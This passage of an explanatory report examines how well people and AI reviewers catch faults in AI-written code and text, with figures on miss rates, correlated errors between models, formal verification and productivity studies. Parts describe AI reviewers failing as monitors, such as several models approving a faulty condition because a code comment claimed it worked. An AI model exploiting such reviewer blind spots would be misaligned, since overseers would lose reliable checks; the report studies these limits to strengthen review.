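In the earlier example, a better model cuts the number of faulty code changes from 5 in every 100 to 1. If reviewers missed 20% of faults with the old model, one fault escaped per 100 changes. With the better model, 0.2 would escape if reviewers stayed equally alert, and 0.5 would escape if the rarity of faults raised their miss rate to 50%. In the second case, users would still be better off than before, but they would lose over a third of the possible improvement. Reviewers would catch one fault in every 200 changes, down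 from eight.

The number of escaped errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. It rises only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In this example that can't happen, because even a reviewer who missed everything would let through one fault per 100 changes, the same as before. The prevalence effect is therefore a poor reason to prefer a less accurate tool. But it does mean that a reviewer who caught 80% of last year's errors may catch a smaller share of this year's, which matters more if the few that remain are more serious.

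None of the experiments described above tested the prevalence effect on AI output, because none varied how often the AI was wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than a doctor would see with the AI scribe in Taylor and colleagues' pilot. The effect also comes from research on searching images, and reading a pull request is slower and more deliberate. The nearest evidence is the survey finding that clinicians who had seen errors checked more. If seeing errors keeps people alert, they may be less alert when using a tool that rarely makes them.

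### Does using the tools erode the skill of checking?

A reviewer needs to know enough to recognise a mistake, and people have usually gained that knowledge by doing the work themselves. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026. Software engineers, some with AI help and some without, completed a task using a software library that was new to them. Those with AI help were slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is the skill closest to review.

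But in the same experiment, participants who asked the AI questions generally did better on the quiz than those who only had it generate code. The difference might come from the people rather than the method, since curious engineers may both ask more questions and learn more. Still, it suggests that the damage comes from letting the AI do the thinking, and people can use AI tools without doing that.

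AI tools can also provide practice in checking. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) changed a programming exercise for 917 students so that whenever the AI wrote a correct program, the system planted a small, realistic bug in it before the student saw it. Students often responded to these bugs by editing the code directly, and they described the exercise as useful practice in reading, reviewing and debugging. The study didn't test whether they later became better at finding faults on their own.

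Anthropic's experiment measured what people learned about something new, so it doesn't show that experienced developers forget how to review after using agents for years. Beginners are the more immediate concern. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, and they had gained that experience by making their own judgements.

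### What helps reviewers find more

Good evidence supports keeping changes small. A controlled experiment on code review found that reviewers are more effective when changes are smaller, and another found fewer false alarms when developers separated unrelated changes. Neither experiment used AI-written code, but Singh and colleagues' result on complexity is consistent with both. Pull requests nevertheless seem to be getting larger. In LeadDev's survey, 67% of respondents said pull requests had grown since they adopted AI tools. A team can tell its agents to submit work in smaller pieces, which adds little work for the agents.

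Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell reviewers that an AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants validated and repaired AI-written code. Participants who knew that an AI wrote it did some kinds of checking more thoroughly and performed better. A much larger experiment by Singh and colleagues found that a label had no effect on whether people accepted a revision. A label is easy to add and may help, but teams shouldn't rely on it.

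Concrete evidence of a fault is more useful than a general warning. In Pădurean and colleagues' exercise, students saw which tests had failed, and their next attempt succeeded more often after a planted bug than after a failure caused by their own prompt. They already knew that something was wrong, which most reviewers in the experiments above failed to discover. For the library's booking page, a test that logs in as one group and tries to open another group's booking would give the reviewer the same advantage.

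Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' work, and having a second person inspect changes after a long run of approvals. Both ideas are sensible, but their study tested neither. A team could test them by planting known faults in a sample of changes, counting how many its reviewers report, and removing any that remain before the merge. It would also need to record the faults that reach users, which only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations do.

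## Can software take over the checking?

Software can take over much of the checking, more for code than for text. AI reviewers now find many bugs that people miss, but the best still missed 28% of known bugs in one 2026 test and accepted 45% of faulty patches in another. A computer-checked proof is far more dependable, but it proves only its formal statement, and someone has to confirm that the statement is the right one.

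### What a pass establishes

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | The code gave the expected results in the cases somebody wrote down | All other cases, and whether the expected results were right |
| Static analysis | The tool found none of the patterns it looks for | Faults that match no pattern, including most misunderstandings of the task |
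| AI reviewer | A model read the change and reported nothing serious | Anything the model overlooked |
| Formal verification | The code meets its formal specification for every input | Whether the specification is right, and everything outside the proof |

Tests cover very few cases. If the library takes bookings by the hour, a day has 300 possible slots, so one existing booking and one new request can combine in 90,000 ways. The faulty booking function passed two tests, which covered only two of these combinations. A computer could try all 90,000 in under a second, but if bookings can start at any minute, there are more than a trillion combinations. A failed test does give developers a concrete example they can reproduce.

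Static analysis means examining code without running it. A compiler does this when it rejects a program that supplies a date where a number belongs, and its check covers parts of the program that no test reaches. Other analysers look for known dangers. A simple rule can flag the unsafe call in Kimi K3's import code, which remained after 33 of the model's own checks. But the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can answer such questions about behaviour for every program. An analyser must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. It also can't determine who is allowed to see a booking unless somebody writes that rule down.

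An AI reviewer can compare a change with the request behind it and comment on almost any kind of fault, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of patterns. But a clean review doesn't guarantee that the change has no faults, so the review's value depends on how often the reviewer is right.

### AI reviewers at work

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer made up of several agents that look for bugs in parallel and check one another's findings to filter out false alarms. The reviewer ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments. Anthropic runs it on nearly all its own pull requests, and the share that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A person, not the tool, still decides whether to approve a change.

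Those figures are encouraging, but a substantive comment doesn't necessarily identify a bug, and an engineer may ignore a doubtful comment without marking it as incorrect. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* lists two similar measures for its own reviewer: users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, and whether developers resolve flagged issues before merging. All these measures cover only the comments the tool made, but a team that wants to stop reading code needs to know about the faults it missed.

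Developers generally like AI review. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% of respondents said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made them worse. But the researchers found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of having too much to review.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of AI's move into code review, compared 207 GitHub projects before and after AI reviewers joined, using 1.02 million reviewed pull requests. Decisions became faster in two of the three groups of projects, which together contain 78% of the projects. The time per thousand lines of code fell from 8.5 days to about 6 in one group and from 10.4 days to about 5.9 in the other. The third group, which had adopted AI reviewers early and heavily, did not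 become significantly faster. Review quality didn't improve in any group.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because Zhong and colleagues measured quality by six warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a very large change, rather than by counting bugs. The sign that increased most was one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which occurred in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents. A bot that reviews every change will trigger this sign automatically.

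More worryingly, the study found that when agents led the review, they usually did the inspection and a person then added one short comment. In one example, that person couldn't reproduce the bug the change was meant to fix, but wrote that "the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged it. Decisions may be faster partly because people rely on inspections they haven't checked.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, by the same team (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), compares suggestions from people and agents in 278,790 review conversations that ran to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from agents. But agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673, so developers used about 14,500 from each group. They left about 73,000 of the agents' suggestions unused.

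Some unused suggestions identify real problems. The team read 383 that had drawn a reply but no adoption. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of them and unnecessary in 16.4%, but in another 24.0% the developer had fixed the problem in a different way. People also asked questions, which agents rarely did. In about 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, people were trying to understand it, for instance by asking why a change removed something. Such questions can uncover requirements that nobody wrote down.

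### Bugs caught and false alarms

To count the bugs that a reviewer misses, researchers need to know which bugs are in the code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 bugs from the histories of 98 open-source projects. People had found half of them while reviewing the change and the other half only after it was merged. The researchers gave each original change to AI reviewers without telling them that it contained a bug, then checked whether any of a reviewer's five most serious findings identified the bug. Most of the team works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, but the best-performing model was Anthropic's.

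That model, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, while Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, found 47.7%. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is strong evidence that adding AI review to human review catches more bugs. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs in the benchmark and missed the other half, so people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1%, though a different split would change that figure.

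The reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that can't be seen in the changed lines alone. On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs in them required knowledge of the rest of the project. Across the six frontier models in the test, 95.6% of runs opened the file with the bug, but only 56.2% identified the bug. The agents ran code in only 8% of their steps. In one task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both contained the claim that it worked.

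Yang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The other comments could have been real faults, trivial points or mistakes.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured both kinds of error, though on a much smaller and narrower sample of 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a Python web framework. All had passed the benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. At its high-effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong fixes (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones (6%). At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller model, accepted 28 wrong fixes and rejected 4 correct ones at high effort.

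These results probably look worse than Yang and colleagues' because the usual tests had already removed the easier faults. The stricter standards are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable decisions. The researchers build a tool that uses AI review to decide which changes go through, yet they concluded that no setting they tried was a strong gate.

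A reviewer with these error rates only modestly raises the share of accepted fixes that are right. If one fix in six is wrong, 83% are right before review, and 91% of the fixes that Opus 5.5 accepts at high effort would be right.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

A second reviewer helps most when it tends to catch the flaws the first one misses. Suppose 10% of changes are flawed and each of two reviewers misses 30% of the flawed ones. In 1,000 changes, 100 are flawed and the first reviewer misses 30, or 3% of all changes. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 30% of those 30, so 9 get through, or 0.9%. If it misses 80% of them because both reviewers have similar blind spots, 24 get through, or 2.4%, so the second reviewer has made little difference.

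Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this overlap. If the reviewers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the flawed changes, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With both miss rates at 30%, this becomes 0.09 + 0.21*ρ*.

| Correlation between misses | Flawed changes that both miss | Share of all changes that are flawed and get through |
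|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 1.4% |
| 0.42 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 0.71 | 24% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 3.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether statements were true or false. The average correlation between two models' errors ranged from about 0.25 to 0.42, depending on how the researchers read the models' judgements and whether the two models came from the same family. If code reviewers' errors are similarly correlated, the second reviewer in the example would cut escaped faults from 3% to between 1.4% and 1.8%. This reduction is still worth having, though well short of what independent reviewers would achieve. The models judged short statements, not code, so these figures are only a rough guide.

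Choosing a second model from another company helps only a little. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation in Gorbett and colleagues' tests, but it barely changed how often both accepted a false statement. The models' individual accuracy mattered more, so a weak second reviewer can be worse than a strong one even if its mistakes overlap less with the first reviewer's.

The evidence on code is similar. Yang and colleagues found that a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs that had escaped human review. Pooling three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews of each code change raised that to 53.6%, and pooling reviews from three different models raised it to 52.8%.

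In a smaller experiment with 150 planted errors, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, paired a review by the model that wrote the work with a review by a different model. The pair found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But the pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Song also couldn't verify some of the records for the original model.

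Older research suggests that better models may share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them. The models tested are now well out of date, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on the current leading models.

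In practice, the AI tool that reviews code often comes from the same product as the one that wrote it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counts 187,464 AI-written pull requests that Copilot reviewed, 89% of which Copilot had also written. Codex had written 87% of those it reviewed. There's no sign that either tool is more lenient with its own work, and Copilot left more comments on its own pull requests than on those of other products. But a misunderstanding that led to a fault may also keep the reviewer from seeing it.

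AI reviewers miss some bugs because they lack information, which a different model won't supply. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which Claude caught five ordinary bugs in every run. When a bug depended on an unstated business rule, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, Claude criticized a different assumption and declared the code correct. A panel of four models from three families showed the same range. If a library needs fifteen minutes between bookings for cleaning, telling one reviewer about the rule will help more than adding three reviewers who don't know it.

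### What software can check in text

Simple software can catch invented sources and quotations, but not a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support. A language model can attempt that harder check by reading the claim alongside a passage from the source and judging whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. This makes it practical to check every citation in a long report, which few human editors have time to do. But several models can make the same mistake. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges on about 1,000 items and estimated that the panel provided as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of the mistakes on those items, the judges reported a contradiction where there was none.

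Taking a majority vote among models can give worse answers than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a user without an answer key couldn't have known which one to believe.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some of these errors without an answer key. A checker puts a claim and its opposite to the model separately. If the model answers yes both when asked whether 61 is less than 72 and when asked whether 61 is greater than 72, one answer must be wrong. For the library's report, the manager could ask whether the records show that evening bookings rose, and then ask in a fresh session whether they show that evening bookings fell. The check is easy to add, but it can't find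 an error the model makes consistently, by accepting a false claim and rejecting its opposite. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers found that when two models accepted the same false statement, 22% to 70% of these shared errors were consistent in this way, depending on the dataset.

A support checker also works only from the claims in the text and the passages somebody gives it, so it won't catch an omission such as the library's closed mornings.

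### Proof, and what somebody meant to prove

Formal verification removes the problem of untested cases. Someone writes a specification in a precise logical language, a person or a model writes a proof that the code meets it, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers all trillion-odd combinations of bookings.

Suppose the library asks for a proof that whenever the booking function returns `True`, the new booking overlaps no existing one. The correct function from earlier meets this specification, and so does this one:

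```python
def can_book(start, end, booked):
    return False
```

A function that always returns `False` never accepts an overlapping booking, but it also rejects every valid one. The specification should have required the function to return `True` exactly when there is no overlap. Even then, a function proved to meet the specification would accept back-to-back bookings at a library that needs time for cleaning. The proof would also cover only this function. If two people request the same room at the same moment, the site might approve both requests before it records either one, even if the function meets its specification.

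Machine checking works best in mathematics, because the product is an argument and the claim is usually short and exact. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so the check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company withdrew three over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Somebody has to follow the argument in each of the other 400 or so to know whether it holds.

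A proof checker will reject a step that is invalid because of a wrong sign, but it will accept a theorem stated with the wrong sign if the proof of that statement is valid. A reader of a machine-checked paper can therefore skip the proof, but still has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it.

Formal statements can mislead even careful readers. When Lean subtracts whole numbers that can't be negative, 3 − 5 equals 0. This convention is harmless to anyone who knows about it, but a formal theorem that relies on it may differ from its English version. A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from such assumptions, so the checker will accept the proof. Another model can translate the formal statement back into English, which makes a mismatch easier to spot, but someone who knows the original question still has to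 decide whether the translation matches it.

This is much less work than checking a long proof, so mathematics gains a lot. Software gains less because its specifications are longer and keep changing, and many requirements exist only in people's heads. Formal verification makes most sense for small, stable parts where a fault would do great harm, such as the code that decides who can read which records. The council's report has no formal specification.

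### How the Claude Code team divides the work

The Claude Code team decides how much human review a change needs based on which part of the product it affects. Two of its members, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, explained the system in a July 2026 interview (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*). The most important parts have code owners, people responsible for their quality, who must approve every change. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. Shihipar said that an AI reviewer examines every pull request and often does most of the reviewing.

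The AI reviewer increasingly does all the checking for changes to the product's outer layers. Wu said it took more than six months to get there. People reviewed everything at first, and the team stopped requiring human review for particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to be catching every issue in them. When a fault causes an incident, the team finds the pull request responsible and adds it to a collection of test cases. Each new version of the reviewer, and each new model, must pass these tests before the team relies on it.

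This approach fits the independent evidence. Yang and colleagues also conclude that only narrow, low-stakes changes are ready to go without human review. The approach also gives the team evidence about its own code, which matters because AI reviewers' performance varied so much between open-source and private projects. But "every issue" can only include the issues somebody found. Once people stop reviewing a set of files, the team learns what the AI reviewer missed only when it causes visible trouble, and a security flaw may cause none until somebody exploits it. Having a person review a random sample of the outer-layer changes would help catch these misses, though neither Wu nor Shihipar mentioned doing so.

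## What does checking cost, and when is it worth doing?

Checking AI output mostly takes time from people who understand the work, and many teams are running short of that time. In three large studies from 2026, AI tools increased the amount of code faster than developers could review it or turn it into finished software. A check is worth doing when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost. Careful review is usually worthwhile for code that protects private records, but may not be for a page's colour scheme.

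### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the head of technology at a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

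The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they adopted the tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. Output rose only about 12% when a developer started using the tools, and the rest of the gain came with accumulated use.

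The remaining growth occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Better models and AI reviewers may have caused some of it, but the data can't show how much. Two stricter statistical methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%. Neither gain was statistically clear, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

People may game a public target, for instance by splitting one change into three pull requests. That doesn't seem to have happened, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Developers also worked only about one extra day a month.

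The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and most of the extra reviews people did were approvals without comment.

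Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. These figures exclude the time people spent steering the agent or reading its output.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But the company had three times as many pull requests, so it was undoing many more changes in total. The revert rate also doesn't account for security flaws nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain. Other companies should probably expect smaller gains, because this one paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

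### From lines of code to finished software

Pull requests are an intermediate product, so Demirer and colleagues traced the effect of AI through to releases. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. They avoided same-year comparisons because developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately.

The gains shrank at almost every step. These are the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete and for the interactive agents that work beside a developer:

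| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The 741% figure needs careful interpretation because agents tend to write wordier code than people do. The release figure is uncertain for other reasons. It covers only developers who had issued a release shortly before adopting the tool, and it varies from 29% for Claude Code to about zero for Codex. Releases also lag behind coding, so some of the gain may have come after the study's 30 weeks.

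Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they are getting busy, which would make any tool seem to increase their output. To see how much this matters, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool with no AI in it, and found a 23% rise in commits. Even if that whole rise came from timing, most of the 109% rise found with agents would remain.

The study has no data on companies' internal software and does not measure quality directly. App store data give some indication of usefulness. The number of new iPhone apps per month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to try them.

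Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI tools with firms that had not yet adopted them. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November version of their paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. After a firm adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%. Resolved issues, or tasks the firm had marked as finished, rose by 13.7%, but this estimate was only borderline statistically significant.

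The time from submitting a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%, partly because changes waited longer for a reviewer and partly because reviews took longer. Reviewers wrote 38.6% more comments per change. Firms moved people towards review, cutting labour spent on coding by 22.7% and increasing labour spent on review by 43.4%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

The gain in finished work may be growing. The August version of the paper found no significant increase in resolved issues and ruled out an increase of more than 12%, and the November estimate is above that limit. But the November version covers more months and a different number of firms, so the higher estimate doesn't prove that firms have become better at finishing work.

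Woodruff thinks the gap between pull requests and finished work exists because reviewers catch bad changes and send them back. That probably explains part of the gap, but good changes stuck in a queue would have the same effect. Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, suggested other reasons when it described an early version of the study. Engineers might spend the time they save on extra testing or tidying old code, and cautious firms might use AI mainly for minor work. Engineers could also be taking on harder tasks, but the August version found no sign that the typical issue was getting longer.

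### Why the three studies can all be right

A doubling, a 20% gain and a borderline 14% look like rival answers to one question, but they measure different things.

| | *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Demirer and colleagues | Chen and Stratton, November version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who adopted AI | Developers at one keen company | Individuals with public projects | Whole firms |
| Pull requests | +109% in all, about +46% tied to AI use | +65% | +36% |
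| Finished work | Not measured | Releases +20% | Resolved issues +14%, borderline |
| Human review | Twice the load per reviewer, fewer comments | Not measured | 56% longer to approval, more comments |

All three studies found a substantial rise in pull requests. Chen and Stratton found the smallest, probably because a firm that adopts the tools still has engineers who seldom use them. In the two studies that measured finished work, it rose much less than pull requests did. The same may be true at the company that doubled its output, but nobody measured finished work there.

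The studies seem to disagree about review because companies responded to the same shortage of human review time in different ways. Most firms let the queue grow and put more people on it, so human reviewers did more per change. The single company sent much of the work to AI reviewers and eventually approved some changes automatically, so its human reviewers did less per change. Even there, a change labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from its first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer.

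None of the three found a clear fall in quality, but all measured quality crudely. A 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research group on software delivery, was less reassuring. More than 80% of its nearly 5,000 respondents said AI had made them more productive, Scientific American reports, but according to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the same research linked AI adoption to faster but less stable delivery. This is a weaker reason for concern than a rise in reverts or bug reports would have been, because the link may have other causes and the tools of 2025 made more mistakes than current ones.

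### An early trial that found a slowdown

People still often cite an older randomised trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025, as evidence that AI makes experienced developers slower. As *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes it, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

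In February, METR (2026) reported that it did not find the slowdown again in a new experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because the developers who gain most from AI had become unwilling to work without it. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they struggled to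 say how long either had taken.

The developers in the original trial were wrong about whether AI was saving them any time, so surveys in which people estimate their own savings are still weak evidence.

### Why much more code yields little more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage of production combines the output of the stage before with new human effort. Let *X* be the amount of work arriving at a stage, such as code waiting for review, and *H* the human effort available there. If the two matter equally, the stage's output is

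*Y* = (0.5*X*⁻³ + 0.5*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, extra code is useless without extra review, while at one or above, enough code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for review. The −3 in the formula comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25.

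When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is also 1. If AI doubles the code while human effort stays the same, the formula becomes (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or 1.21, so output rises by 21%. With unlimited code and the same human effort, the first term disappears, leaving 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so output can rise by at most 26%.

| Code arriving (*X*) | Gain with human effort fixed | Gain with 20% more human effort |
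|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 2 | 21% | 42% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| Unlimited | 26% | 51% |

Once the code has doubled, doubling it again adds about four percentage points. A 20% increase in human effort adds 21 points.

The equal weights are only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75 for the arriving work and 0.25 for human effort, which raises the limit for a single stage to 59%. But code has to pass through five more stages before release. If human effort stayed fixed at all five, their formula would limit the gain in releases to less than 10%, even with unlimited code. The actual gain with interactive agents was 20%, presumably because agents also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

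Demirer and colleagues call this exercise suggestive, because they fitted a very simple model to a handful of figures for autocomplete. The model also doesn't prove that review in particular is the obstacle, since any later stage that depends on people would have the same effect. But people who run software teams do tend to name review as the obstacle. According to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows the team down any more, but verification, review and security do. Gergely writes in *The Pulse* that engineering directors began discussing this in January.

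The limit depends on human effort staying fixed, so a team can loosen it by adding people, getting more done in each hour of review, or letting AI do more of the later work. Demirer, interviewed by Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, recommends moving staff to the final stages and using AI to cut red tape around approvals. Smaller code changes and better tests also help reviewers get through more work in the same time.

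Hiring more reviewers is a slow remedy because new employees need time to learn the code, and in Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. How quickly review improves could matter a great deal. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review keeps improving at its present rate, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Five-year simulations depend heavily on their assumptions, so the size of the gap is a better guide than either number.

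Woodruff warns that the prospect of the larger gain will tempt firms to approve changes faster without understanding them any better.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a check costs *k*. The work contains an error with probability *p*, the check catches it with probability *c*, and an error that escapes causes a loss *L*. On average the check prevents a loss of *p* × *c* × *L*, so it pays when

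*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*, or equivalently *p* > *k* / (*c* × *L*)

Suppose a review takes forty minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, so it costs $60, and it catches 60% of errors. If an escaped error costs $5,000, review saves money when more than 2% of changes, or one in 50, contain such an error (60 / (0.6 × 5,000) = 0.02). If an escaped error costs $500,000, the threshold drops to 0.02%, or one change in 5,000.

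| Loss from an escaped error | Error rate above which a $60 review pays |
|---|---|
| $500 | 20% |
| $5,000 | 2% |
| $50,000 | 0.2% |
| $500,000 | 0.02% |

Review that catches fewer errors is worth doing only when errors are more common. If reviewers catch only a third of errors, as the physicians checking AI-drafted messages did, the error rate needed to justify review at a $5,000 loss rises from 2% to 3.6%.

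The error rate and the loss must refer to the same kind of error. About 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests later needed a verified fix, which is well above 2%, but many of those faults surely cost much less than $5,000. It is better to calculate the savings from catching each kind of error separately, then add them. Suppose a change to the library's booking page has a 4% chance of a nuisance fault that costs $500 and a 0.1% chance of a privacy leak that costs $200,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of nuisance faults and 40% of leaks saves an average of $12 per change on nuisance faults and $80 on leaks. The $92 total exceeds the $60 cost of the review, mostly because of the rare privacy leak.

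If the same reviewer catches only 20% of leaks, the total falls to $52 and the review no longer pays for itself. The library should then look for a better check. It could pay someone $300 to write a test that tries to open another group's booking. Over 500 later changes, that works out to 60 cents per change.

Earlier checks also reduce the value of later ones, because they leave fewer faults to find. Suppose 5% of changes contain a $5,000 fault and an AI reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving 1.5% of changes faulty. A human reviewer who catches 60% of the remaining faults prevents an average loss of $45 per change, less than the $60 the review costs. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same faults, the human review is worth even less. If each fault would cost $500,000 instead, the same human review would be worth $4,500 per change.

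Teams rarely know their error rate, and low rates are hard to establish. If a team examines *n* changes and finds no serious fault, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is under 2% takes about 150 changes without a serious fault, and showing that it is under 0.02% takes about 15,000. The team also has to be sure it would have noticed any serious fault among them. A good record over a few months therefore can't justify ending review of the most dangerous code.

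The reviewer's wages are only part of the cost of a check. A change that waits three days for approval delays whatever depends on it, and a false alarm wastes the author's time. When reviewers are already fully occupied, each review displaces another, so the team should start with the changes where an hour of review prevents the greatest loss. People who read one another's changes also learn how the system works, which makes them better reviewers later, a benefit the formula omits.

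A team can also reduce the loss a fault causes. If it releases a new booking page to one branch library first and can restore the old page within minutes, an ordinary fault leads to only a few phone calls. This helps little with a privacy leak, because restoring the old page doesn't undo the disclosure.

### More output with fewer errors

A lower error rate reduces the number of errors that get past review only if the volume of work doesn't grow enough to offset it. In the example below, reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the changes they read, and each review costs $60.

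| | Before | Twice the volume, half the error rate | The same, with no extra review time |
|---|---|---|---|
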